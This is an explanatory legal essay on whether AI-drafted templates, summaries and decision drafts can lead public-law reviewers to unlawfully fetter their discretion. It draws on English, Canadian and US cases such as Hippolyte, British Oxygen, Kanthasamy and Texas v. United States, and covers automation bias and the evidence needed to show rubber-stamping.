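# Can AI-generated templates unlawfully fetter the judgment of human reviewers?

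## What it means to fetter a discretion, and what AI drafting tools do

Under administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, a court can set aside a public official's decision if the official fettered their discretion. Officials fetter their discretion when they have a choice and do not make it, usually because they treat a policy, a rule or an office habit as if it had already settled the case. Officials have long worked from standard forms and stock paragraphs, and some now also work from file summaries, proposed reasons and sometimes whole decisions written by a language model. Older cases on policies and forms partly answer whether using such text can unlawfully fetter an official's discretion.

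### One refusal

Jeanell Hippolyte came to the United Kingdom from St Lucia in August 2000, aged 17. She left when her studies ended and has lived there continuously only since August 2020. In December 2022 she applied for indefinite leave to remain (the right to stay without a time limit) under the Windrush Scheme, a Home Office policy for long-settled Commonwealth citizens and some of their children. The policy required continuous residence since arrival, which Hippolyte could not show, so the Home Office refused her application and refused it again on review. When her lawyers asked why nobody had considered an exception, the department replied that it had not thought discretion appropriate "as mandatory requirements have not been met".

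Suppose the department had stored that sentence as a template, meaning prepared wording or structure for a decision, which a reviewer fills in, edits or approves. (Nothing in the judgment suggests it had.) An official opens the file, finds the gap in residence, selects the paragraph and sends the letter. The letter is still unlawful, even though the official has made no mistake about the facts or the terms of the policy.

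The reason is that, under the Immigration Act 1971, the Home Secretary "may" give leave to remain even to a person who qualifies under no rule or scheme. This is a discretion: a legal power to choose between outcomes, which its holder must exercise in each case. A policy is guidance that an authority writes for its own decisions, without the force of legislation, so the Windrush Scheme could guide the Home Secretary's choice but not remove it. In *R (Hippolyte) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the Court of Appeal read the word "as" in the department's reply to mean "because". Hippolyte's failure to meet the policy was the department's only reason for not considering an exception to it, and Lord Justice Singh held that this was a failure to exercise the discretion at all.

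To fetter a discretion is to give it up unlawfully by treating a policy, rule or practice as if it settled the case. Authorities may still adopt policies, and in the UK Supreme Court's *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), Lord Sales and Lord Burnett explained why they need them. Where many officials exercise the same power in a stream of cases, a policy reduces arbitrary differences between them, and a published one lets people foresee how an authority will treat them. A policy need not mention exceptions, but the official must be willing to consider one. This is why the House of Lords could uphold a policy with a fixed threshold in *British Oxygen*, the leading case. The Government Legal Department's *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), a guide for civil servants, describes a policy that did fetter a discretion. The Work and Pensions Secretary had power to deduct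 "any sum", within limits, from a claimant's Universal Credit to pay off fines, and adopted a policy of always deducting the maximum, which the High Court found unlawful. Officials did not have to examine every claimant's finances unprompted, but they had to be prepared to depart from the policy when somebody pleaded hardship.

A stiffly worded template is therefore not a fetter merely because of its wording. But when the Home Office also argued that Hippolyte had applied on the wrong form, the Court of Appeal answered that a policy about forms can itself become a fetter if officials apply it rigidly. Singh gave the example of an authority that accepts only online applications and so rejects a letter from someone with no computer. He added that undue insistence on forms carries a risk that officials lose sight of the whole person and ask instead how close the applicant comes to a given category.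 He was discussing forms that applicants fill in, but the concern extends easily to forms that officials fill in.

Hippolyte's claim was for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public decision was lawfully made. According to the Welsh Government's *Making good decisions* (2021), another guide for public authorities, a court on judicial review, unlike an appeal court, may not replace the decision with its own, and it cannot grant a remedy simply because it would have decided differently. The High Court had agreed that the Home Secretary fettered her discretion, but it refused a remedy under a statute that bars one where it is "highly likely" that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. The Court of Appeal reversed that refusal because there was no evidence of what the Home Secretary would have decided and the judge had drifted into deciding the merits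 himself. Hippolyte had won a new, lawful decision by someone prepared to consider her case, though Singh warned that she might well lose again.

### Four neighbouring errors

The Welsh Government lists fettering separately from several other grounds of judicial review, but acknowledges that the boundaries between them are not fixed and that claimants often plead more than one. Four of these other grounds are easily confused with fettering, and an AI draft could plausibly lead a reviewer to make a decision that is open to challenge on any of them.

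A relevant consideration is a matter the law requires the decision-maker to take into account. An official who thinks about waiving the residence rule for Hippolyte, but forgets that she has two children whose interests the law obliges the Home Office to consider, has exercised the discretion but ignored a relevant consideration. According to the Government Legal Department's summary of the law, an official need only consider what the statute identifies, expressly or by implication, and anything else so obviously material that no reasonable official would leave it out. The official decides how much weight to give each matter, and may give a relevant one no weight at all if that is rational.

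Obeying someone else's instruction, which lawyers call acting under dictation, is a different failure. An official acts under dictation if she would have granted leave but refuses because a colleague in another department told her to. Officials may take outside advice, but the Government Legal Department warns them against rubber-stamping other people's recommendations and asks for a conscious choice by the correct authority.

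Unlawful delegation occurs when someone or something else makes a decision that the law gives to a named person. Prison managers did this when they authorised keeping two prisoners in segregation beyond 72 hours, although the Prison Rules reserved that authority to the Secretary of State. The official who handles Hippolyte's file is in a different position, because English courts accept that ministers cannot decide everything personally and treat a departmental official's act as the minister's own, within limits.

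Inadequate reasons are a fault in the explanation of a decision, and they can occur without fettering. An official who weighs Hippolyte's circumstances with care and then writes only "your application does not succeed", where the law requires reasons, has exercised the discretion properly but explained too little. Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, gives the two main purposes of the duty to give reasons as informing the person concerned and enabling courts and other authorities to review the decision. Fettering can also occur without inadequate reasons, since a fluent, well-organised letter may go out when nobody has actually made the decision. Language models are very good at writing fluent letters, so this second possibility needs closer attention.

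Singh distinguished failing to exercise a discretion from failing to consider one relevant matter when exercising it, and said that courts should be especially slow to predict what an authority would have decided if it had failed to exercise its discretion at all. A claimant who proves a fetter is therefore more likely to get the decision sent back.

### Where there is a choice to fetter

An official's discretion can be fettered only if the official has a choice. The Government Legal Department distinguishes powers, which leave room for discretion, from duties, which do not; as a rule, "may" in a statute signals a power and "shall" a duty. But courts sometimes read "may" as imposing a duty, for instance where an applicant for a licence has met every requirement in the legislation.

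*Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) gives the example of a local health authority that inspects fruit sellers. If the authority finds rotten fruit, it must choose between closing the shop, imposing a fine and publicising the matter in the local newspaper. A template that offers the inspector only the closure order could fetter that choice. If the law instead required every shop with rotten fruit to close, the same template could not fetter the inspector's discretion, because there would be no choice to make. An inspector who relied on the prepared wording might still record sound fruit as rotten, but the shopkeeper would have to challenge that as an error of fact.

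Covilla points out that deciding whether fruit is "rotten" also takes judgment, and that some legal systems treat such judgments as a kind of discretion. German law allows a fully automated administrative decision only where legislation authorises it and the official has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

Sometimes a fixed rule and a discretion apply to the same case. The Immigration Rules, which ministers lay before Parliament, may be mandatory in their terms, and an official who applies them as mandatory does not fetter any discretion. But the Home Secretary keeps a residual discretion to grant leave outside the Rules, and the principle against fettering applies to it. A template reading "you do not meet the requirements of the Rules" may therefore fully answer a request for leave under the Rules but fail to address the same applicant's request for leave outside them.

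### What the reviewer sees

An AI drafting tool uses a language model to summarise a file, propose reasons or write a decision for a person to approve. The reviewer is the person who works from the template or draft and is legally responsible for the decision. Without the tool, the reviewer would have roughly four jobs: to read the file, to pick out the facts and arguments that matter, to weigh them and choose an outcome, and to write down why. Tools differ in how many of these jobs they take over.

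The most modest tool is a menu of prepared paragraphs of reasons, perhaps with the likeliest at the top, from which the reviewer picks. Offices had such lists long before language models, and much of their content is boilerplate, standard wording repeated across decisions whatever the facts. In principle, the menu replaces only the writing, because the reviewer has already read and weighed the case and chosen an outcome, but in practice the list may influence that choice. If it has nine paragraphs for refusal and none for an exception, granting the exception takes extra effort.

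When a reviewer relies on an AI summary instead of reading the file, the tool does much of the selecting of what matters. The Court of Appeal upheld a ban on a herbal product by a minister who had read a human-written summary of the objections. The Government Legal Department takes the case to mean that a decision-maker may rely on a summary if it contains every material fact that is not insignificant. A reviewer who has only the summary cannot check whether it meets that condition, because finding omissions requires comparing it with the file.

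When a tool recommends an outcome, the reviewer sees "refuse" or "grant", or a risk score that implies one of them. The tool has already weighed the case, but the reviewer must still read the file and write the reasons, and may find while writing that there are no reasons for the recommendation.

A complete draft decision removes that check as well. Pesch describes how such a system might handle a building permit. The applicant files standardised documents, and the authority feeds them into the system. The model drafts a full decision with an explanation. The official checks the draft, then issues it unchanged, alters it, or writes a different decision. The software now does all four of the reviewer's jobs, and the reviewer checks the result. Pesch expects this to save a lot of time, partly because officials would spend less of it extracting the relevant information from complicated files.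 That is a real benefit, but a reviewer might have found a reason to decide otherwise during that time.

Pesch describes some systems in which the language model settles on the outcome while writing the text, and others in which a separate component fixes the outcome first and the model then writes an explanation for it. In both cases, Pesch argues, the reasons in the draft are never the reasons why the model produced it, since the model predicts likely words and does not weigh legal considerations. Pesch thinks the draft can still supply valid reasons, because an official who checks it and agrees with it adopts its reasons, even without changing a word. Nobody then needs to know how the software arrived at them. This seems right, since administrative law has never required officials to compose their own sentences, but it depends on the official checking the draft. Pesch accepts that the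 model's text cannot satisfy the duty to give reasons if the draft goes out without meaningful human involvement, which is the standard data protection law uses to separate human decisions from those treated as automated.

### Automation bias and the law

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching and checking for oneself. Researchers first noticed it in aircraft cockpits, and Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka's 1996 definition is still widely used. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, brought the idea to English administrative law, along with Mosier and Skitka's distinction between omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

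The distinction fits the tools fairly well. A summary that leaves out one of Hippolyte's sons' diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder can lead to an omission error, and a mistaken recommendation to refuse can lead to a commission error. A complete draft can lead to both, and the omission may be harder to catch because a wrong statement is on the page for the reviewer to question.

Experiments on how strongly officials show this tendency have given mixed results, but even a strong tendency would not amount to a legal fetter. A reviewer who leans heavily on drafts and approves nearly all of them shows some automation bias, but has not fettered their discretion if they remain ready to depart from a draft when an applicant gives a reason. The Home Office fettered its discretion in Hippolyte's case because it misunderstood its own policy, and there was no suggestion that software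 played any part. Solicitors at the law firm Capsticks, in *Discretion restated* (2026), nonetheless read the judgment as a warning to authorities that plan to automate.

The difficult case lies in between. Suppose that a reviewer would make an exception but, having read only the draft, never learns of the fact that calls for one. This is narrowing, which means that the reviewer considers fewer facts, arguments or outcomes than they would without the template or draft. If the test for fettering is willingness to consider exceptions, this reviewer may not have fettered their discretion, since they were willing throughout. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that unreflectively following an automated prompt could be a fetter, but they also list failure to take account of a relevant consideration and breach of the duty to make sufficient inquiries as grounds that might fit. They noted in 2023 that the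 courts had not yet applied any of these principles to automation bias.

Proof is a further obstacle. Hippolyte succeeded because the department had put its error in writing, and Kazim and Tomlinson expect such admissions to be rare. Over-reliance is more likely to show in an authority's own data, as a long run of decisions in which reviewers hardly ever depart from what the system proposes. But the authority may not collect those data, let alone publish them. Even with a complete record, a court would have to decide whether reviewers who agreed with nearly every draft had stopped exercising their discretion or had simply been reading good drafts.

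## English and Canadian cases on policies applied as rules

The Home Office lost Jeanell Hippolyte's case because it treated a policy as if it settled the matter. But in the leading English case on fettering, a government department won even though it had applied a fixed limit just as strictly to a claim for a large sum.

### The £20 cylinders

Until 1966, companies in Britain could claim investment allowances as of right. The Industrial Development Act 1966 replaced these with grants that the Board of Trade "may" make, normally 20% of the cost of new plant. The British Oxygen Company asked for grants on the equipment it used to deliver oxygen, nitrogen and other gases. Its claims for tankers and hydrogen trailers failed because the Act excluded vehicles. Its ordinary gas cylinders were not vehicles, but they cost about £20 each, and the Board had decided to pay nothing on any item costing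 less than £25.

The company learned of the limit in July 1966, three weeks before the Act came into force, from a letter about some stand-by equipment. The Board wrote that the limit would apply "in this case, as in all others". Over the first three years of the scheme, the company spent more than £4 million on cylinders. A 20% grant on all of them would have come to more than £800,000, which the company stood to lose because each cylinder cost only about £20.

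In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords rejected the company's argument that an authority with a discretion may not make a rule for itself about how it will use that discretion in future. Lord Reid, whose speech three of the other four judges adopted, found no guidance in the Act on which eligible companies should get grants. The minister could therefore refuse grants for whole classes of spending, unless he acted in bad faith or so unreasonably that he could not have genuinely exercised the discretion. Reid saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. A department that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have developed a policy precise enough to be called a rule, and he had no objection to that if the department was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". It could consider written representations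 without holding an oral hearing.

This "willing to listen" test concerns how officials treat an argument, so an authority can pass it and still refuse every application. The Board's officers had carefully considered everything the company put to them, and Reid had no doubt they would continue to do so. The company won little more than a right to have the minister decide whether the cylinders were eligible, in case he later changed his mind about the limit. It also had to pay three-quarters of his costs.

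Some of the Board's letters resembled the one that lost the Home Office its case. In October 1967 the Board wrote that, even if the company was right about the meaning of the Act, it would "feel bound to refuse" a grant in the exercise of its discretion. That wording suggests the Board did not think it had a choice. Reid did not discuss the phrase and relied on how the officers had dealt with the company's arguments. His approach suggests that an unfortunate stock sentence need not make a decision unlawful if other evidence shows that somebody considered the case. In Hippolyte's case the evidence was the correspondence itself, which suggested that nobody had.

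Viscount Dilhorne agreed that the company should lose but doubted that the test suited a limit of this kind. He thought it "somewhat pointless and a waste of time" to consider an application that was certain to fail under the policy, since the company could instead ask the Board to change the policy. He also pointed out that an exception for bulk purchases would give large buyers a grant on the same articles for which small buyers got nothing, which Parliament could not have intended.

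Dilhorne has a point about prices, since a £20 cylinder costs £20 whoever buys it and it is hard to think of a fact about the buyer that would make a difference. But many rules stand in for something harder to measure. The High Court judge in Hippolyte's case called continuous residence a proxy for strong ties with the United Kingdom, and her lawyers argued in the Court of Appeal that she could prove such ties in other ways. An applicant is far more likely to have "something new to say" about a proxy than about a price. A stock paragraph recording that an item cost less than £25 therefore leaves out very little, but one recording a gap in residence may leave out the applicant's ties with the United Kingdom, which the residence rule was meant to measure.

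Reid added that an authority may sometimes have to listen to a substantial argument for changing the policy itself. A junior reviewer who picks from a menu of prepared paragraphs cannot change the policy, and the menu usually has no paragraph for referring the argument to someone who can. The authority may then fail to consider such arguments even though its reviewers read every letter.

### Refusing to hear, and giving the choice away

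Reid took his phrase about not shutting one's ears from *Rex v Port of London Authority Ex parte Kynoch Ltd* (1919). Kynoch owned land beside the Thames and needed the Port of London Authority's permission to build a deep-water wharf there. The Authority refused because Parliament had given the Authority itself the job of providing such facilities. Lord Justice Bankes described two ways a body might handle such a request. It might adopt a policy in good faith, tell the applicant what the policy was, hear the applicant out, and then refuse unless the case was exceptional. Bankes saw no objection to this if the reasons for the policy were legitimate. The body might instead decide in advance not to hear any application of a particular kind, whoever made it, and so refuse to exercise its discretion. Kynoch lost because the Authority had considered its application fully on the merits.

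A blanket refusal to consider requests is easier to build into a computer system than into a letter. If an online form will not proceed until a certain box is filled in, requests from applicants who cannot fill it in never reach an official. The Home Office faced this problem in a 2022 case, recounted by the Court of Appeal in Hippolyte, about a policy requiring visa applicants to supply biometric data. Its counsel conceded during the hearing that the department would not automatically reject an application without the data, and would consider on the merits whether to waive or defer the requirement.

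In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), decided in the same year as *British Oxygen*, the housing minister's policy left the decision to another minister. His standing practice was to refuse permission for mineral working on certain farmland unless the Minister of Agriculture dropped his objection. According to *Local Government* (2018), a digest of English cases, Mr Justice Willis decided that the courts should not interfere with a minister's planning policies, but that a minister may not use a policy to dictate how to exercise a discretion. The housing minister could take his colleague's advice, but he could not adopt a practice of always following it.

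Kazim and Tomlinson base their suggestion about automated prompts on *Lavender*, and the comparison holds up to a point. A software recommendation can work as a veto just as a colleague's objection can, with much the same effect on the applicant. But the fault in *Lavender* was a standing practice that the court could identify and condemn, and a reviewer does not adopt such a practice merely by happening to agree with fifty recommendations in a row. The situation would be much closer to *Lavender* if an office instructed reviewers not to depart from the tool's recommendation without approval from the team that runs it, especially if that team never gave approval.

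### Exceptions that exist only on paper

Once authorities knew that they had to be willing to listen, they could protect themselves by adding a sentence about exceptional circumstances to every policy and refusal letter. The courts then had to decide whether the authorities would actually consider exceptions. Several of the cases come from the 1990s, when English county councils had discretion to fund students on courses that carried no mandatory grant, and many chose to fund very few.

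Warwickshire County Council's general policy was to make no discretionary awards to students, but it considered each case individually for exceptional circumstances. Its published examples included disability, health or personal difficulties, and a lack of other funding. Simon Williams wanted an award to take the Legal Practice Course, the vocational training for solicitors. He told the council that he planned to practise criminal law, which paid too little for him to repay a loan. The council decided that his circumstances were not exceptional, and Mr Justice Schiemann dismissed his claim, according to The Independent's *LAW REPORTS : Grant policy was unlawful* (1995), whose headline contradicts the result. Schiemann held that a council could not lawfully decide to make no awards at all, but that it could decide to spend very little and could generally leave out students who had other sources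 of money.

In *Regina v Warwickshire County Council, Ex parte Collymore* (1995), Mr Justice Judge questioned the same council's over-rigid application of a policy. The two decisions are consistent, because officials can unlawfully apply a policy whose terms are lawful. A claimant who challenges only how a policy is applied needs evidence of what officials do.

Three years later, two other councils, Buckinghamshire and Wiltshire, produced such evidence. They had refused Pawan Sharma and Lakhbir Kaur grants for the same course. The Lawyer's *Litigation recent decisions* (1998) reports that the letters said it was not council policy to make such awards and invited the applicants to appeal if they could set out exceptional circumstances, without explaining what might count as exceptional. An office could paste that wording into every refusal. Mr Justice Scott Baker nevertheless rejected the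 claim. According to CASCAIDr's *Buckinghamshire County Council, ex parte Sharma; Wiltshire County Council, ex parte Kaur* (2017), an advice organisation's note of the case, he did so because the councils' appeal procedure and statistics on how many appeals had succeeded dispelled any suggestion of fettering.

Successful appeals are good evidence against a blanket rule, since under a blanket rule there would be none. The absence of successes is weaker evidence of one, and its strength depends on the number of appeals. Suppose one appeal in twenty deserves to succeed and officials decide every appeal properly. The chance that none succeeds is still about 36% for 20 appeals (0.95^20), but only about 0.6% for 100. So a court should give little weight to 20 failures but should expect an explanation for 100. The council might have a good one, such as that the letter invites everyone to appeal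 and hardly anyone who does has a case. In *Texas v. United States*, American judges also treated approval rates as evidence of whether officials were really exercising discretion.

For an AI drafting tool, the nearest equivalent to a successful appeal is a case in which the reviewer changed the proposed outcome, not just the wording. A log showing that reviewers altered 60% of drafts would not rebut a claim of fettering if they corrected names and dates but never changed a refusal to a grant.

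Some authorities have an exceptions procedure that works only for the kinds of exception they anticipated. Home Office guidance on leave outside the Immigration Rules referred to compelling compassionate factors, and the department treated these as the only grounds. Lord Justice Singh rejected this in Hippolyte's case because the principle against fettering requires the Home Secretary to be willing to consider any factor. A drop-down list of permitted exceptions would be open to the same objection unless the reviewer could also enter one that was not listed.

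Internal records can help or hurt an authority's case. The Home Office found emails from December 2021 in which an official had asked whether an exception for Hippolyte would be in the "spirit" of the Windrush Scheme, and thought it would not. The emails gave real reasons of a kind missing from the department's letters, but they came to light only for the appeal, and the Court of Appeal doubted that it could properly admit them so late. It added that in any case they did not show that a lawful decision would have had the same outcome. An office that keeps only the final letter, with no record of how the reviewer got from draft to decision, may have no such evidence.

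### Policies written in unqualified terms

English law does not require every policy to state that exceptions are possible, as two councils found when they challenged a national policy on affordable housing. In November 2014 the government announced that planning authorities "should not" seek affordable housing contributions from developers on sites of ten homes or fewer, within a limit on floor space. The policy set a lower threshold for designated rural areas but did not otherwise mention local circumstances. Under the planning statutes, an authority must follow its own development plan unless other material considerations indicate otherwise. The High Court judge who first heard the case held that the policy was unlawful because it purported to override local plans in every case.

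Lord Justice Laws and Lord Justice Treacy rejected that reasoning in the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government v West Berkshire* (2016). They said that a decision-maker must consider every case individually and cannot blindly follow a policy without considering the argument that this case is an exception. But a policy-maker may state the policy in unqualified terms, without adding that the law requires decision-makers to consider exceptions. The judges thought that attaching a "health warning" to every policy statement would be idle and probably confusing. The rule against fettering is a legal requirement about how policy is applied, and the judge below had "conflated what the policy says with how it may lawfully be deployed".

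In the High Court, the government's counsel said that local circumstances might justify an exception to the thresholds, and that each authority would decide how much weight to give those circumstances. The judge was not persuaded, because nothing in the policy suggested this. The appeal judges thought that counsel had merely described how the law treats any such policy, and that the policy was lawful without his explanation.

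A policy may not, however, contradict the aims of the statute under which officials will apply it. The government could say how much weight it thought its policy deserved, but could not "lay down the law about it". The court also agreed with an earlier ruling that advice to ignore development plans would have been unlawful. An instruction in a template to disregard any letter from the applicant's family would be unlawful for the same reason if the statute required reviewers to consider the family.

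The two principles apply whether or not the same person writes the policy and takes the decision. This matters for AI drafting tools because the people who write a tool's instructions will rarely approve its drafts. An instruction such as "refuse if residence is not continuous" looks like an unqualified policy, and under *West Berkshire* its wording alone would not make it unlawful. But the judges in that case could assume that planning authorities reading the policy knew the planning statutes and would add the missing qualification. A language model that follows its instruction literally will not add it, and its drafts will not indicate that the reviewer could decide otherwise, so the reviewer must remember the qualification in every case.

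*West Berkshire* also gives less protection to a decision letter than to a policy. A policy sets out in advance how the authority would like officials to decide, so the fact that it mentions no exceptions proves little about any particular case. A decision letter explains why an official decided as they did. If the only reason it gives is failure to meet the policy, a court may well accept that this was the only reason, as happened with the Home Office's letter to Hippolyte's lawyers. Unqualified sentences that are harmless in a policy can therefore become evidence against an authority that copies them into its refusal template.

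### A Canadian guideline that survived

Canadian courts apply much the same principle, and have applied it to guidance that is closer to a script. In 2003 the chairperson of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board issued Guideline 7, on how to conduct asylum hearings. Its "standard practice" was for a Board official, or the member deciding the claim, to question the claimant before the claimant's own lawyer did. Members could change the order "in exceptional circumstances". Until then the order had varied by city. Lawyers generally went first in Toronto, while in Montreal and Ottawa the member or official seems to have gone first unless the lawyer asked to. The Board wanted hearings to be more consistent and faster. Between 1997–98 and 2001–02, new claims had risen from about 23,000 to over 45,000 a year, and the backlog from about 27,000 to nearly 49,000.

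Daniel Thamotharem, a Tamil from Sri Lanka, objected to the new order of questioning before his hearing. He did not argue that anything about his own case made it unfair to question him first, and there was no evidence that he was especially vulnerable. The Board's official questioned him first, and he lost. In the Federal Court (2006), Justice Blanchard held that Guideline 7 fettered the members' discretion because its mandatory language, its narrow description of exceptional circumstances and the Board's expectation that members comply together in effect dictated the procedure. In another set of cases a few months later, Justice Mosley reached the opposite conclusion about the guideline, because its text allowed members to let the lawyer go first and some had done so.

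In *Minister of Citizenship and Immigration v. Thamotharem* (2007), the Federal Court of Appeal agreed with Mosley. Justice Evans noted that the guideline expressly directed members to consider whether the facts warranted a different order, and that the evidence did not establish that members ignored this direction and "slavishly" kept to the standard order regardless of the facts. He also accepted that fairness might sometimes require the claimant's lawyer to go first. As in the English student grant cases, much depended on how officials applied the exception in practice.

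Blanchard's third reason, the Board's expectation of compliance, deserves attention despite the result of the appeal. An exception in the text does little good if members think that using it will count against them. Similarly, a reviewer can nearly always reject an AI draft by pressing a button, but has a reason not to if each rejection requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature while an approval requires neither. *Thamotharem* does not rule out a claim on this basis, but the claimant would need evidence that the pressure affected reviewers' decisions.

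Thamotharem was also attacking the guideline itself, so he had to show something about how members in general behaved. Attacking one decision is usually easier, because the official's own reasons may supply the proof. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Stemijon Investments Ltd. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2011) concerned a discretion under the Income Tax Act to relieve taxpayers of penalties and interest. It established that a decision is unreasonable if the official relied on a policy alone. Canadian courts normally ask whether a discretionary decision was reasonable, and after *Stemijon* a claimant who proves fettering has shown that it was not, even if someone who had considered the whole case might reasonably have reached the same result.

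### How three adjectives became a test

In the next case, the officer considered the applicant's evidence at some length but still fettered her discretion. Jeyakannan Kanthasamy, also a Tamil from Sri Lanka, was 16 when his family sent him to an uncle in Canada in April 2010, after the Sri Lankan army and police had detained and questioned him. After his refugee claim failed, he asked for permission under section 25(1) of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act to apply for permanent residence from within Canada. That section allows the minister to exempt people from the Act's ordinary requirements where "humanitarian and compassionate considerations" justify it. The officer refused because she was not satisfied that returning to Sri Lanka would cause him "unusual and undeserved or disproportionate" hardship.

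Those adjectives come from ministerial guidelines, not section 25(1) itself. The guidelines were meant to help officers apply a very open phrase. They described the officer's task as assessing hardship and defined the kinds that would qualify. Hardship was "unusual and undeserved" if the Act did not anticipate or address it and the person could not control it. It was "disproportionate" if it had an unreasonable impact on the applicant because of their personal circumstances. The guidelines were neither binding nor meant to be exhaustive, but an officer would understandably find these definitions easier to apply than the word "compassionate".

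In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Kanthasamy v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2015), Justice Abella, writing for five of the seven judges, criticized the officer for taking each circumstance separately and asking whether it amounted to hardship of the required kind. The officer accepted a psychologist's diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder, adjustment disorder and depression, but then wanted evidence about whether Kanthasamy had sought treatment and whether he could get it in Sri Lanka. She did not ask how removal from Canada would affect his mental health. She considered the discrimination that young Tamils faced, but in effect gave it no weight because he had not shown that anyone would target him personally. She also applied the same hardship test to his interests as a child. Asking whether his hardship was "undeserved" made little sense, because a child can hardly ever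 be said to deserve hardship.

Numbers can illustrate the effect of taking the circumstances one at a time, though no officer could really score hardship this way. Suppose that relief requires 10 points of hardship, and that an applicant's ill health is worth 6, the discrimination 5 and his youth 4. An officer who adds them up gets 15 and grants relief. An officer who asks whether each one reaches 10 finds that none does and refuses. Both officers accept the same evidence, but the second has treated a description of the overall standard as a threshold that each circumstance must meet on its own.

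Abella called this "literal obedience" to words that were not in the statute. She held that it had fettered the officer's discretion and made the decision unreasonable. Officers could still use the guidelines, provided they treated the three adjectives as descriptions of cases that might deserve relief and remained free to give weight to circumstances the adjectives did not fit.

The willing-to-listen test needs some care here, because the officer did listen to Kanthasamy, at least in the ordinary sense. She read his psychological report and discussed his arguments. But the guideline's wording changed the question she asked about each of them, and so how much each could count. Guidance can narrow a conscientious reviewer's judgment in this way even if she has never thought of it as binding. A template with a separate heading for each of the three adjectives, and a box under each heading for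 "met" or "not met", would encourage this mistake. So would an AI draft that went through the applicant's circumstances in order and ended each paragraph by finding that the hardship was not unusual, undeserved or disproportionate. Canadian visa officers now work with software that offers them prepared reasons for refusal.

Justices Moldaver and Wagner dissented. They agreed that an officer must not require each piece of evidence to meet the threshold alone, or apply the guidelines as a strict legal test. They also thought the hardship test too inflexible, and proposed asking instead whether decent, fair-minded Canadians would find it "simply unacceptable" to refuse relief. But they did not believe the officer had made either mistake. They thought she had used the guidelines' familiar words to express a judgment about the whole case, and that courts should not dissect an officer's reasons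 too finely. They noted that Kanthasamy had been one day short of 18 when he applied and would be returning to his immediate family.

The disagreement was largely about how to read one officer's reasons. If she repeats the guideline's adjectives after each point, she may be applying them as a test, or she may be using the only vocabulary her department has given her. The majority had some other evidence that she applied them as a test, since she had demanded proof about treatment and personal targeting that makes sense only if each item had to qualify separately. Where an AI drafting tool has written the reasons, the adjectives will be weaker evidence of what the reviewer thought, because the reviewer may not have chosen any of the words. But if Pesch is right that a reviewer who checks and approves a draft adopts its reasons, and those reasons apply the wrong test, it is hard to see why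 the authority should be allowed to say that the reviewer privately applied the right one.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) responded to the judgment by withdrawing the wording. IRCC's *Program delivery update* (2016) told staff that the hardship test "is no longer to be used". This went further than the majority, which had allowed officers to keep the adjectives as a guide. The department may have doubted that officers who had long treated the adjectives as a standard would start treating them as a guide. A commentator in *Canadian Lawyer* wrote that for years the three adjectives had turned a discretion to show compassion into an inquiry into fault, work skills and savings.

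Removing a paragraph from an AI drafting tool may take more work than withdrawing it from a manual, if the tool learned its style from old decisions or retrieves them as models. The refusals written before 2016 would still refer often to unusual, undeserved and disproportionate hardship, and a tool that imitated them could keep giving reviewers a test that their own department had abandoned.

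## Texas v. United States: approval rates and standard forms as evidence

In the student grant cases, two English councils cited figures for successful appeals to show that they considered exceptions. In *Texas v. United States*, 26 American states cited a federal agency's approval figures to argue that its officials had no real choice. The judges who accepted this argument did not call the problem fettering, a word American courts rarely use. Those courts usually ask whether an agency has made a new legal rule without following the required procedure.

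### Guidance that binds in practice

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must generally publish a proposal and invite public comment before making a rule with the force of law. It can issue a general statement of policy without these steps, because such a statement is supposed to leave officials free to decide each case. Notice and comment is slow, so agencies have a reason to call a document a policy statement even when their officials will apply it as a rule. Courts therefore consider whether the document binds people in practice, whatever the agency calls it.

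In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), Judge Randolph applied this test to a dispute about air pollution permits. State authorities issue the permits, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can block any permit it objects to. An existing EPA rule required states to add regular monitoring to a permit if the emission standard for that kind of plant had none. In 1998 the EPA posted 19 pages of "guidance" on its website, telling states to review the monitoring in most existing standards and add more wherever they found it inadequate. Power companies and industry associations objected.

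The EPA replied that the document was not binding, and pointed to a closing paragraph that described its policies as "intended solely as guidance". Randolph called this paragraph boilerplate because the EPA had put it at the end of all its guidance since 1991. The rest of the document consisted of orders, and nearly every state had followed them. Some states were insisting on instruments that measured smoke continuously, even where the standard required only that a trained observer look at the plume. Randolph held that a document is binding "for all practical purposes" if the agency acts as though the document controls officials in the field, enforces it like a rule, or leads companies and states to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply with it. The court set the guidance aside because the EPA had in effect amended its rule without the required procedure.

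The English judges in *West Berkshire* thought it pointless to attach a "health warning" to every policy, and Randolph gave the EPA's warning almost no weight. In both countries, then, a sentence preserving the official's freedom does not settle whether a document is lawful, and the court has to find out how officials use it. An English authority that treats such a document as binding fetters its discretion, but an American agency that does the same has usually skipped a procedure, and it may be able to correct this by adopting the same policy as a formal rule.

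### The promise of case-by-case decisions

In November 2014 the Secretary of Homeland Security, Jeh Johnson, announced the Deferred Action for Parents of Americans and Lawful Permanent Residents (DAPA) programme. Deferred action is a decision not to deport someone for a set period. The government can end it at any time, but while it lasts the person may apply for permission to work. About 4.3 million people would have been eligible for DAPA. Applicants needed a son or daughter who was a citizen or lawful permanent resident, and had to have lived in the United States since before 2010. The last of the six criteria was open-ended, requiring that an applicant present "no other factors" that would make deferred action inappropriate "in the exercise of discretion".

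Johnson's memorandum referred to case-by-case decisions more than ten times. Its text clearly allowed an official to refuse someone who met the other five criteria. The states argued that officials would never do so, and that DAPA was therefore a rule that gave deferred action to everyone who qualified.

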